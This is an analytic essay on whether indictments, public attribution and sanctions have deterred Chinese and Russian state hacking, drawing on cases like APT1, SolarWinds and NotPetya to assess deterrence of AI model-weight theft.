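Xi's domestic reforms are the main alternative to American pressure as an explanation for the decline in hacking. Starting in 2012, he cracked down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and in February 2014 he took personal charge of a new body for internet security. At the end of 2015 he brought the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that Xi's reforms had contributed to the decline. The Strategic Support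 Force came too late to explain a decline that began in 2014, unless units were already preparing for the reorganization. The crackdown on corruption came early enough, but it went on for years, so it would fit a decline that began at almost any time.

Xi might have wanted to stop the kind of work described in the case against the five officers. Prosecutors said that Unit 61398 had assigned one of them to work for a state-owned company, where he built a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, argued in 2016 that American attribution was helping Xi to centralise control and fight corruption. If so, the two explanations are compatible, because Xi may have learned something about his own army from the indictments. Proof could matter in this way even when the victim has no doubt who is responsible, but it would not protect model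 weights from a theft that China's leaders had ordered themselves.

Much of the hacking may also have become harder to detect. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes how responsibility for industrial espionage moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers chose their targets more carefully and hid their work better. Prosecutors accuse hackers linked to the ministry of stealing throughout the lull. APT10's alleged campaign ran from 2006 to 2018, and the Justice Department says a front company in Hainan province employed hackers to steal business secrets from 2011 until at least 2018.

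Both campaigns began well before 2014, so the indictments did not cause the ministry to start commercial hacking, though they may have led it to do more. Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes Chinese state hackers as stealthier and better coordinated than they were five years earlier. Their greater stealth makes later counts of detected intrusions less informative.

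Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, mentions another possible substitute for the army's hackers. A surge of Chinese investment and company purchases in the United States and Europe gave China other access to foreign technology, which may have reduced its need to hack companies.

The timing therefore shows that neither the agreement nor the threat of sanctions started the decline. It cannot distinguish the effect of the indictments from the effects of Su's arrest or Xi's reforms, or show how much of the decline was real.

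Comparing hacking by type and by target country would help more. If American pressure was the cause, commercial hacking should have fallen more than political spying, and intrusions should have fallen more in the United States than in countries that had made no threats. FireEye did find that some activity had moved to Taiwan, India and Japan. But China's security concerns in Asia were also growing at the time, so it may have had other reasons to spy there.

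### Whether the indictments failed

A week after the APT10 indictment, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) argued in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* that the charges had failed to deter China. They think the penalty is too small, because an indicted officer cannot safely travel to the United States and may suffer some embarrassment, while China gains technology worth billions of dollars. They accept that detected hacking fell after 2014, but think better concealment and Xi's reforms are more likely explanations than the indictments. In any case, China continued its commercial hacking after agreeing in 2015 to stop.

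They also argue that indictments can make matters worse, because a government that announces huge losses and then punishes hardly anyone shows other countries that it is unable or unwilling to retaliate. They compare such a government to one that responds to billions of dollars' worth of burglaries by proudly charging a few burglars and putting almost none of them on trial.

The United States had a stronger penalty available in sanctions, which the Treasury had been able to impose for hacking since 2015. It had used them against Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never against China for commercial theft. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked sanctions in the APT10 case because he feared they would harm trade talks with China. Goldsmith and Williams add that sanctions could have led China to retaliate against American companies that depend on its market.

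Goldsmith and Williams are persuasive about the penalty, but less so about 2014 and 2015. Their two explanations for the decline are plausible, but FireEye, which has the best available figures, included American pressure among the causes. Even an indictment that does China little harm may have made the threat of sanctions more believable by showing that Washington would accept a dispute with China. There is no sign that the 2014 charges emboldened China in the next two years, though Goldsmith and Williams worry more about other countries that were watching.

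They also set a high standard for deterrence, since a policy that reduces theft for two or three years has deterred some of it. For model weights, the value of such a reduction would depend on what kind it was. If China stopped stealing weights for two years, American developers could release several generations of models in the meantime. But China could still get the weights it most wanted if it only switched to fewer, better-chosen attempts.

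Maurer and Hinck (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, reply that deterrence is the wrong test. In a longer study, *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) identify 24 American cases, with 195 counts against 93 foreign nationals, for hacking or online influence operations with known or suspected state links. Seven of the cases concerned China. Only 6 per cent of the people charged had been arrested, which would be a very poor record if the purpose were to imprison hackers.

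Maurer and Hinck think indictments have several other purposes. An indictment can help win over allies, because prosecutors must be ready to prove its allegations in open court. Publishing the hackers' methods helps companies defend themselves. Naming individuals may discourage freelancers from working for a foreign government, because they could be arrested if they travel. Maurer and Hinck admit, though, that nobody has followed up enough cases to know whether it does.

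Hinck and Maurer largely agree with Goldsmith and Williams about deterrence. They conclude that criminal charges do not appear to hurt states enough to make them stop hacking. They compare prosecuting state hackers to policing organised crime, where police keep arresting people and disrupting their business without expecting to end it.

Their defence of indictments therefore mostly replaces the claim that indictments deter states with a more modest claim about individual hackers and the resources each operation needs. Hackers who have to hide more carefully need more time and money, which raises K in the earlier inequality. That increase would matter little to a state that wanted a frontier model. The threat to travel plans also works better on freelancers than on serving officers, who have less choice about their work.

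Bund offers more support for the original claim. He agrees that the 2014 charges achieved a "temporary reprieve" at best, but he cites findings by the security company CrowdStrike that Chinese groups responded more to indictments than Russian, Iranian or North Korean ones did. APT1, APT3 and APT10 all ceased to operate, at least in their original form, after criminal charges exposed them. However, this shows only that the groups had to reorganise. The Chinese government could still give their work to other people.

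Indictments could do more to deter theft if they led to penalties for the companies that benefit. In autumn 2018, prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, with stealing designs from an American competitor. That same week, the Commerce Department cut off the company's supply of American components, as Maurer and Hinck report. The alleged theft did not involve hacking, but a company that used stolen weights could face the same treatment. The indictment would provide evidence for the penalty, but the loss of suppliers would be the main deterrent.

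The other purposes have drawbacks too. One objection, made in Just Security's *Disrupt, Don't Indict*, is that charging government employees for carrying out orders sets a dangerous precedent for the United States, which has many such employees. Hinck and Maurer write that by 2020 no American ally had brought charges that blamed a foreign state for hacking. American prosecutors have continued to bring charges, and in March 2025 they indicted 12 more Chinese nationals, including two police officials, according to CyberScoop.

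Bund also warned in 2020 that American restrictions on technology sales could weaken deterrence. A Chinese company that can no longer buy American components has more reason to steal the designs, and the United States has less trade left that it can threaten to cut off.

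## Public attribution of Russian operations since 2016

Russia is harder to deter than China was in 2015. Its intelligence agencies hack to spy, to damage infrastructure and to interfere in elections, so it could not satisfy its accusers by ending commercial theft. It has also lost much of its trade with the West since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Western governments have less trade left to threaten.

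Three agencies do most of Russia's state hacking: the GRU (military intelligence), the SVR (foreign intelligence) and the FSB (the security service, which also spies abroad). The table lists five operations that Western governments blamed on them. The delay before attribution runs from the day the operation became public or, for the operation against the chemical weapons organisation, from the day Dutch officers stopped it.

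| Operation | Agency | Delay before formal accusation | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic National Committee, 2016 | GRU | 4 months | 35 Russian officials expelled, two Russian compounds closed, sanctions on the GRU and FSB; later, charges against 12 officers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | GRU | 7½ months | Sanctions; later, charges against six officers |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 2018 | GRU | 6 months | Four officers expelled, seven charged |
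| SolarWinds, 2020 | SVR | 4 months | Ten officials expelled, six technology companies sanctioned, limits on buying Russian government debt |
| Polish power grid, 2025 | FSB | 6 months | Sanctions on more than 30 people and organisations |

### Election interference

In April 2016 the Democratic National Committee asked the security company CrowdStrike to investigate a break-in. CrowdStrike found two groups in the network, one of which had been there since at least the previous summer. On 14 June the committee and CrowdStrike announced that both groups were Russian spies, and several other security companies soon agreed.

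The GRU responded the next day by inventing a hacker called Guccifer 2.0, who claimed responsibility for the break-in and released stolen documents to prove it, as Egloff (2020) describes in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. The American government did not accuse Russia until 7 October, in a short statement with little evidence. Egloff thinks much of the delay came from the administration's fear of seeming to interfere in the election.

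The detailed evidence came in July 2018, 20 months after the election, when prosecutors charged 12 GRU officers. The indictment named the officers and their units, and described how they tricked people into giving up passwords and got into 33 of the committee's computers. It also alleged that somebody using a GRU server in Moscow had searched the web for English phrases shortly before they appeared in Guccifer's first post.

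The indictment charged nobody from the other group, which the United States later identified as part of the SVR. The SVR had been in the same network longer than the GRU, but the main difference was that the GRU published what it stole, while the SVR leaked nothing.

The expulsions and sanctions of December 2016 did not stop the GRU's hacking. American prosecutors say its officers hacked Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign the following spring. In June 2017, the GRU released the NotPetya malware.

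### Sabotage

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but it was built to destroy data. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program and then spread around the world, causing billions of dollars of damage. Ukraine's security service soon blamed Russia, and security companies found links to earlier attacks on the Ukrainian power grid. Russia denied it. The United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners did not publicly accuse the Russian military until February 2018.

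The governments that blamed Russia for NotPetya published little new evidence. According to Egloff, they relied on security companies' findings and on their own reputation for good intelligence. In March 2018 the United States imposed sanctions that cited NotPetya, but the GRU and FSB were already under American sanctions for the 2016 election hacking. A month later the GRU sent four officers to The Hague to hack the OPCW. The GRU also attacked Georgian websites in 2019 and the Viasat satellite network in 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

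The most important recent attribution also concerns sabotage. On 29 and 30 December 2025, hackers tried to wipe computers at two Polish heat and power plants and a system that manages wind and solar power. They failed, but the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* estimates that 500,000 people could have lost electricity.

Within weeks of the attack on Poland's energy systems, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that everything pointed to groups linked to the Russian services (Help Net Security, *Poland repels data-wiping malware attack on energy systems*). It was less clear which service was responsible. The security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya, because the malware resembled Sandworm's earlier work. Poland's computer emergency team instead traced the attackers' servers to hackers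 linked to the FSB. In July 2026, Britain and the EU formally accused the FSB's Centre 16, which intercepts communications.

Few people doubted that the attackers were Russian, but the six months of investigation changed which agency was blamed. That matters to defenders who need to know whose methods to look for. It seems to have mattered less for the penalties. *Cyber / Russia*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes those the EU sanctioned that day as GRU officers, criminals, hacktivists and private companies, and mentions nobody from Centre 16.

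### Espionage

The four officers sent to The Hague in April 2018 parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. The organisation was testing samples from Salisbury, England, where a nerve agent had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Dutch officers caught the men in the act and expelled them. In October the Netherlands published their passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport. The same day, American prosecutors charged the four and three colleagues with hacking anti-doping agencies and other targets.

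The SolarWinds hack is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights, because the hackers got in remotely, copied information and broke nothing. In December 2020 FireEye found that intruders had stolen its hacking tools. The intruders had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds's network-management program. Up to 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the hackers used it to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They left most of the others alone, whereas NotPetya wrecked whatever it reached.

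In April 2021 the White House blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds hack with "high confidence", but it published little evidence. One of the few public clues pointed to another Russian agency, the FSB. The security company Kaspersky had found similarities between the back door used in the hack and a program that researchers associate with Turla, a group that the EU has since said the FSB's Centre 16 controls.

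American agencies do similar spying, so the White House complained mainly about the scale of the SolarWinds operation and what private companies had to spend on cleaning up. It announced the penalties together with others for interfering in the 2020 election, which made it hard for Russia to tell how much of the punishment was for the espionage. The SVR kept hacking. Microsoft reported in October 2021 that the same group had attacked more than 140 cloud resellers and service providers since May. In January 2024, Microsoft said the group had broken into its senior executives' email.

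Sabotage attracts more public accusations than other hacking, partly because its visible effects pressure governments to respond, according to SWP (2024), a German research institute. Espionage can stay out of the news for years. In July 2026 France published a report on the FSB's Centre 16 that included a 2014 intrusion into ministry systems. The report also covered the theft in February 2025 of a large amount of data from a research institute that works with the French defence industry, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

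The penalties were inconsistent. The United States responded to SolarWinds with expulsions and financial restrictions, but it responded to NotPetya, which did much more damage, by sanctioning agencies already under sanctions. The identity of the victim may matter more than the type of operation, since NotPetya mainly targeted Ukraine while SolarWinds compromised the American government. *Strategic Publicity?*, a study of American accusations between 2010 and 2020, found that they came through four separate channels rather than from a unified policy. A state deciding whether to steal weights would have trouble predicting the response from this record.

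### Disputes over the evidence

Egloff argues that accusing a state starts a dispute that the accuser may lose. A government that publishes its evidence shows the hackers how it watches them. If it publishes only some, critics can exploit the gap between the evidence and the conclusion. The accused state can also cast doubt on the accusation, as the GRU did through its Guccifer 2.0 persona. So can politicians, as Donald Trump did in a September 2016 debate when he suggested that the hacker might be Russia, China or somebody who weighed 400 pounds.

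Publishing more evidence does not necessarily settle a dispute over attribution. After the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, several security experts said its evidence was too vague. The FBI's director then revealed that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their internet addresses, and the sceptics immediately challenged that too. Egloff concludes that citing declassified evidence weakened the government's claim because it gave others material for rival explanations. He thinks a government can make a successful accusation without publishing specific data.

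The Sony case only weakly supports this. The sceptics doubted the FBI before it released the extra detail, and they were mostly security specialists and journalists. Deterrence depends more on the governments and companies that would have to impose a penalty, which may have been easier to convince.

Governments have since tried to make their accusations more credible by issuing them jointly. Within a day of the Dutch announcement about the OPCW, 17 other states, the EU and NATO had supported the accusations by the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Egloff argues in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* that such coalitions help when the evidence has to stay secret.

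However, even when many states support an attribution, few may have judged the evidence independently. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, find that states sometimes support an ally's accusation without making their own assessment. New Zealand did this over NotPetya, which Canada blamed only on "actors in Russia". States that do make their own assessments can still all be wrong if they rely on intelligence from the same source. Supporting states still help deterrence if their support means they will join in the punishment.

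### When to accuse

Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, offer a framework for deciding whether to make an accusation public. A government should first decide what it wants to achieve. It should then consider four things that may help or hinder it:

- **Intelligence.** How sure is the government, and would an accusation expose its sources? The Dutch lost little by publishing what they had found in the car. If they had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU, they would have had to reveal much less.
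- **Severity.** What did the hackers intend, what did they achieve, and do other states regard that kind of operation as legitimate? The attempt on the OPCW did little harm, which made it a weaker case for going public.
- **Geopolitics.** How will the accusation affect relations with the accused and other current disputes? Britain wanted support over the Salisbury poisoning, and the Netherlands was in a dispute with Russia over the shooting down of a passenger jet, flight MH17.
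- **Follow-up.** What can the government do next, and who will join it? The Dutch kept the arrests secret for almost six months, which gave them time to organise the allied response.

The framework does not weight its factors, so two governments could use it and reach opposite decisions. It is mainly useful for separating deterrence from other goals that an accusation may serve better. Egloff and Smeets note that most scholars doubt that governments can deter hacking at all.

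One of those goals is to warn potential victims. Anne Neuberger, then a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that network owners fix a flaw faster when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting it. SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* reports that the advice published with the Polish attribution told organisations to turn off outdated ways of managing their network equipment. Such a warning can work even if Russia denies everything and does not intend to stop. After a theft of weights, it could help other AI developers fix the same flaw.

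Another goal of public attribution is to build coalitions. Countries that share secret evidence and make an accusation together find it easier to cooperate on later responses. Britain and the EU imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions when they accused Centre 16.

Governments also use accusations to clarify shared norms of acceptable behaviour. Egloff recommends that they name the rule the hackers broke, as Georgia did when it called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty. Over time, such statements may help establish how international law applies to hacking.

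Public attribution is better suited to setting norms against sabotage and election interference than against espionage. Egloff and Smeets consider the OPCW case a poor one for setting norms because the National Security Agency has itself penetrated the United Nations' networks. The EU's July 2026 statement condemns espionage and sabotage together and then urges Russia to respect international norms, so it is unclear whether the EU objects to spying as such, which its own members also do.

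### A country with little left to lose

By July 2026 Britain had sanctioned more than 3,400 targets for supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. The 24 it announced with the Polish attribution were less than 1 per cent of that number. An asset freeze also has little effect on a GRU officer who keeps no money in Britain. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* argues that wider confrontation with the main hostile states has "largely exhausted" sanctions. It recommends that European governments concentrate on making hacking slower and more expensive.

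In November 2026 the EU sanctioned 24 employees of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow propaganda firm. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of them, and the firm had been under other EU sanctions since 2023. Martin (2026) writes in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that the old and new measures have similar practical effects on the firm, though the new ones give the EU more options in future.

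Russia can expect most Western sanctions to continue for as long as the war in Ukraine does, whether or not it hacks anyone. This weakens deterrence for the reason Baliga and colleagues give. Promising to lift some sanctions if the hacking stopped would restore some of Russia's incentive to refrain, but Western governments are unlikely to offer that during the war.

Russia's denials are a smaller obstacle. Vladimir Putin called the European allegations baseless in June 2026, but governments can impose sanctions without a confession. Denial may help both sides avoid escalation, since neither has to treat the operation as an open attack. Denials matter more when third countries are undecided. In Europe, many people suspect Russia before any government has accused it. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets* (2026) reports that the Kremlin had to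 deny growing speculation that it was behind cyberattacks that spoiled millions of euros' worth of frozen food.

Proof that Russia had stolen model weights would therefore probably add little to deterrence. It would surprise few Western governments, and the obvious penalties are already in place. China has much more trade to lose, so Russia's behaviour is weak evidence of how China would respond to a serious threat of penalties.

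### What continued hacking can show

All three agencies continued to hack after governments exposed them, but the accusations may still have had an effect. As Blagden points out, deterred attacks leave no record. Exposure may also have made the hackers lose time and tools without changing their orders.

Comparing Russian hacking before and after a public accusation doesn't show whether the accusation had a deterrent effect, because Russia's motives also changed. The war gave it stronger reasons to spy on Ukraine's supporters and sabotage their infrastructure, so hacking could have increased even if the threat of punishment prevented some of it. Governments have also become more willing to make accusations, so an increase in public cases may not reflect an increase in attacks.

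Changes in what Russia attacks may be more informative than the total number of attacks. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia tried to influence the 2020 election, but unlike in 2016, they saw no persistent Russian attempts to break into election systems. The indictments may have contributed to this change, but American states had also improved their security, the American military was disrupting Russian operations, and Russia could spread propaganda without breaking into anything.

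Russian sabotage also changed. The data-wiping programs that Russia used against Ukraine in 2022 did not spread worldwide as NotPetya had, although the attack on Viasat cut off internet users in several other European countries. Russia may have become more careful because its enemies had shown that they could identify the GRU, or because it did not want to draw NATO into the war. NotPetya had also infected Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which gave Russia a reason for caution unrelated to attribution.

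## What hacking groups did after they were exposed

The Chinese and Russian cases show how governments responded to accusations. Individual hacking groups can be studied more closely, because security companies track the tools and servers each one uses. Once somebody publishes those details, the group has to replace its tools and servers or risk getting caught, so exposure should cause it to pause or change its methods.

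Armelli, Caudill and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations*, looked for such pauses. They were nine graduate students at Columbia University, working on a question from Standard Chartered Bank. They chose eight hacking groups that security companies had already written about many times. Where possible, they included two from each country to compare groups in similar political circumstances.

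The students counted a disclosure only if it revealed something difficult to replace. Hackers can get a new internet address in minutes, but rewriting their tools or changing how they work takes much longer. The students therefore ignored reports that listed only addresses and file signatures. They included reports that described tools, methods or the traces a group leaves in a network, or that named individual hackers. They then put the disclosures and each group's known attacks on a timeline, and asked experts whether the disclosures explained the gaps between attacks.

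| Group | Linked to | Disruption after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| APT1 | Chinese army | 153 days after a company's report; no recognisable activity after an indictment |
| APT10 | Chinese Ministry of State Security | Seven to ten weeks after a 2017 report; no recognisable activity after an indictment |
| APT28 | Russia's GRU | About three months after an indictment |
| APT29 | Russia's SVR | None clear |
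| APT33 | Iran | None clear |
| APT34 | Iran | Eight to ten weeks after a leak |
| Lazarus | North Korea | None clear |
| Cobalt | Organised crime | None clear |

Exposure often hindered hacking groups briefly but generally did not stop their operations. Armelli and colleagues conclude that these disclosures failed if their purpose was to deter hacking. Even the two Chinese groups that disappeared had probably passed their staff and targets to other units.

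### How one group recovered

Exposure disrupted the work of APT1, a group that stole files from companies. Mandiant's report of 19 February 2013 published the group's internet addresses, domain names, malware and methods, and identified three of its members. Within a day, somebody in the group had changed the registration details of four of the domains in the report. The group then abandoned much of its network of servers and began to rebuild its tools.

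As far as Mandiant could see, APT1 broke into no new networks for 33 days after the report. It started again at a reduced level on 25 March, and by 22 July it was as busy as before. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies* describes the group as shutting down immediately after the report, but that is true only of the first five weeks. In March 2014 another security company found APT1 still using domains that Mandiant and others had exposed.

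Armelli and colleagues think the recovery took five months mainly because APT1 wrote its own malware. It had more than 40 malware families and apparently relied on a few skilled developers, one of whom Mandiant had named. The dates come from Mandiant, which had an interest in showing that its report mattered, but the defence company Lockheed Martin also saw attacks on its networks fall straight away.

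The five months APT1 spent rebuilding were a setback, but they did not undo any of its earlier thefts. A group that had already copied a model's weights could tolerate a much longer pause.

### What made a disclosure more disruptive

Indictments disrupted groups more than company reports did. APT1 and APT10 kept operating after every report about them and disappeared only when prosecutors charged their members. But the comparison covers only four groups, and of the other two, APT28 returned after about three months and Lazarus carried on.

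The most effective of the other disclosures either revealed a great deal at once or gave the victims time to prepare. In March 2019 an anonymous source leaked APT34's tools, details of its servers, 13,000 stolen credentials and the identities of people connected with it. This stopped the group for eight to ten weeks, whereas more than 20 ordinary reports had not visibly interrupted it. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC told APT10's victims about its findings before publishing them, so the victims could all remove the hackers from their networks at the same time.

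APT34 recovered quickly. By June 2019 it was posing as Cambridge researchers on LinkedIn to spread three new pieces of malware. FireEye described the malware in July, and by January 2020 the group was using an updated version of one piece against an American company.

Company reports also seem to have had less effect after about 2014, when groups began to develop new tools continuously. A group that already has its next set of tools can keep operating when a report exposes the current set. Armelli and colleagues warn that exposure may have encouraged this continuous development, since every group that kept operating became more capable.

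The study's explanations for the differences between groups are less convincing. It predicts that groups with custom-built tools will suffer more from exposure, and it explains APT1's slow recovery this way. But it attributes APT34's fast recovery to custom tools that were easy to update. The study considers seven possible influences on only eight groups, so it cannot separate the effect of each influence.

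Analysts at the defence company BAE Systems reached a similar overall conclusion, Dark Reading reports. Most of the groups they examined switched to new servers and continued. One Iranian group, Operation Cleaver, shut down after a report in late 2014, but the analysts suspect that its members spent nearly a year regrouping and came back as OilRig, also known as APT34. Saher Naumaan, one of the analysts, thinks groups no longer feel they have to disappear because governments now treat such spying as normal.

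### Indictments and motives

In the doctoral dissertation *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, Nguyen (2022) is more optimistic about indictments. "Bare" indictments charge people who are from countries without an extradition treaty with the United States and who will probably never stand trial. Nguyen argues that these indictments can still deter because they publicly label the hackers as criminals. The label also reflects on the government behind them, much as an employer answers for what its employees do at work.

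Nguyen finds that whether an indictment alone deters hackers depends on what they want. It tends to deter those who seek status, because the label takes away the respect they were after, and thrill-seekers, for whom the consequences outweigh the fun. It tends not to deter those who seek profit, such as Lazarus, which raises money for North Korea.

The Columbia findings on Lazarus and Cobalt support the last point. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Nguyen's main example of deterred status-seekers is APT1, but Su Bin's arrest and Xi's reforms could also explain that group's behavior. Her example of thrill-seekers is the Iranians behind SamSam, whose attacks stopped as soon as the charges became public. But SamSam was ransomware, and if its operators were really after profit, the case counts against the theory.

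Nguyen infers hackers' motives from their behavior, and argues that Chinese and Iranian hackers have shifted from seeking status to seeking profit. This could mean that indictments deterred the status-seekers, but it is good evidence only if the motives can be established without looking at who stopped hacking and who continued.

A public accusation can also give a state some of the status it wants. One expert told Armelli and colleagues that Russia enjoys the publicity because it makes the country look powerful. APT29 has used news about itself as bait in its emails. Nguyen finds that indicting Russian state hackers did not deter disinformation campaigns.

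Nguyen treats scientific and commercial progress as sources of prestige for China. On this view, a Chinese company that presented stolen weights as its own invention would risk its reputation, but an army that ran them in secret would not.

Indictments are also uncommon. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, cites a database of 155 suspected state operations that affected American targets between 2005 and 2020. He counts 15 indictments, or about one for every ten operations. The ratio is approximate because some indictments cover several operations and the United States did not start bringing them until 2014. The database also includes only discovered operations.

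### Sanctions

Sanctions can hurt people who will never stand trial, by freezing their assets and forbidding others to do business with them. Computer Weekly reports that Gonzalo Saiz, who studied sanctions in 2025 for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that they rarely stop hacking operations outright but can make them riskier and less profitable. Friedman (2026), in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, similarly argues that American sanctions and prosecutions contribute to "cumulative" deterrence even when the hacking continues.

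Cumulative deterrence is difficult to disprove because any amount of continued hacking is compatible with it. Testing it would require data on how much sanctions harm hackers, which are scarce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* says there is limited evidence that EU sanctions cause major financial disruption, partly because of poor monitoring. The experts in Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* also complain that the EU does not properly track whether its targets lose access to money or infrastructure. They regard late sanctions as largely symbolic and say hackers can get around sanctions that only one country imposes.

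Saiz and Nguyen disagree somewhat about when to use sanctions. Saiz thinks the American experience shows the value of combining them with other measures in sequence. Nguyen argues that imposing sanctions too early weakens an indictment, because the hackers then have nothing more to fear. Her argument fits China in 2015, although a threat that is never carried out eventually loses credibility.

In August 2026 the United States charged people connected with the Mabna Institute, an Iranian hacking-for-hire group, and announced sanctions the following week. *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (Starks, 2026) describes the sanctions as part of a much wider economic campaign against Iran. If Iran expected that campaign anyway, the sanctions had the same weakness as those on Russia.

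Sanctions may do more to discourage people from joining a hacking group than to stop the state that runs it. Chatham House, another British think tank, lists this among the assumptions behind cyber sanctions, and adds that their effectiveness is hard to measure. Students, like freelancers, have more to lose than serving officers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* that the sanctions Britain and the EU announced in July 2026 covered a front company that recruited hackers from universities.

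Sanctions can also hinder the intelligence agencies of the country that imposes them. RUSI warns that sanctions may remove technology through which British spies could have entered an adversary's networks. After a theft of weights, a government might need that kind of access to find out who was running the model.

### Disrupting hackers instead of deterring them

Since 2018 the US military has followed a doctrine called persistent engagement, which means continually disrupting hostile hackers instead of relying on threats of retaliation. US Cyber Command, which carries it out, operates inside foreign networks and publishes samples of other countries' malware so that companies can defend themselves.

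Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett developed much of the theory. Their premise is that computer networks are all connected, so rival states are in constant contact. According to Lawfare, they think this makes deterrence futile. A threat of retaliation suits rare and dramatic acts such as a nuclear attack. *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence 'Agreed Competition'* (Fischerkeller and Harknett, 2019) is about hacking campaigns that bring strategic gains without war.

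A review in War on the Rocks explains that these gains usually take the form of a fait accompli, in which one state takes something limited before the other can respond. China's theft of aircraft designs is an example, and a theft of model weights would be another. A state that considers its response only after a theft will always be too late. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, therefore argues that security depends on keeping the initiative. The theory's advocates also expect rivals to learn from repeated clashes what each will tolerate, and to settle into limits without a formal agreement.

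Under persistent engagement, Cyber Command needs attribution to know whose servers to disrupt, but it does not have to convince anyone else. Publishing proof is then useful mainly if it slows the hackers down or helps others keep them out. Armelli and colleagues think that disclosures can do both to some extent, but that exposing one group at a time is not enough. In 2016, for instance, removing only one of the two Russian groups from the Democratic National Committee's network would have left the other in place.

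The record of persistent engagement is hard to defend. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, find no obvious reduction in hostile hacking after eight years of the doctrine. They criticize commanders for reporting dozens of activities to Congress but no case in which an adversary backed down. Because the theory offers only one remedy, its supporters can respond to failure only by calling for more of it. Healey and Snyder also note that one of the steepest falls in hacking followed political pressure on China, not a military operation. This counts against persistent engagement, though the causes of the fall are disputed.

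Healey and Snyder also doubt that rivals will learn the same rules. The American military might accept a Chinese intrusion as ordinary spying while the Justice Department indicts the people responsible. China would then have trouble working out what the United States objects to.

Those who defend deterrence mostly want to improve it. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott) recommends a separate strategy for each adversary and clearer signals about what would provoke a response. The differences between the Chinese and Russian groups in the Columbia study support this. *Think tank proposes strengthening accountability, international cooperation through cyber deterrence strategy* (Beard, 2025) reports that James Siebens of the Stimson Center wants a wider range of consequences. On this view, past penalties failed because they were too weak or too slow, so their failure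 does not show that deterrence is impossible.

### The operations nobody sees

Deterred attacks leave no record, so researchers can count only the attacks that went ahead, all of which are failures of deterrence. The record would therefore contain only failures whether deterrence worked often or never.

Armelli and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect of a first exposure, because their selection favored groups with many reports. Suppose security companies expose ten groups and six give up. The companies keep writing about the four that carry on, so a researcher who selects groups with many reports will study only those four and conclude that exposure never works.

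Other biases make exposure look more effective than it is. The most careful groups may never be exposed, and they would probably recover faster than the ones that were. A state would presumably choose such a group to steal the weights of a frontier model. The study also measures activity through public reports, so a group that hides better appears to have stopped. Many analysts believed APT29 had gone quiet, but in October 2019 ESET revealed that it had kept working with new tools.

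Some pauses after exposure are coincidences. Cobalt alternated between attacking and resting about every two months, so a report published just before a rest would have seemed to cause it. A better test would compare exposed groups with similar unexposed ones, but researchers know little about unexposed groups.

Research on sanctions has a similar problem. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, a study of known cases, includes only sanctions that governments imposed, so it excludes threats that worked without being carried out. It would leave out the American threat to sanction Chinese companies in 2015, which may have deterred more than many of the sanctions that followed elsewhere.

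Booth and Reddie (2026) tried to get around the problem in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* with a wargame called Tantalus. Each player chose an action, then saw any threats from the other players before deciding whether to go through with it. The researchers could therefore observe deterrence when a player planned an attack and dropped it after a threat. They collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players.

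Players' threats were as likely to deter a cyberattack as a conventional one. But players made threats to deter cyberattacks far less often, apparently because they thought cyberattacks were inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that governments may be neglecting an effective way to deter them.

This is evidence against the claim that cyber operations cannot be deterred at all. It is weaker evidence on whether a government could deter the theft of weights, because players in a game do not face the pressures of real officials, and secretly copying a file is different from attacking another country. Players could also threaten nuclear retaliation, which no government could credibly do over a stolen file.

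## Chinese espionage that was already presumed

Players in the wargame seldom threatened anyone over a cyberattack. The United States has often been just as reluctant to punish China, even when it had little doubt that China was responsible. The table lists four major intrusions in which China was an early suspect, as it would be after a theft of model weights.

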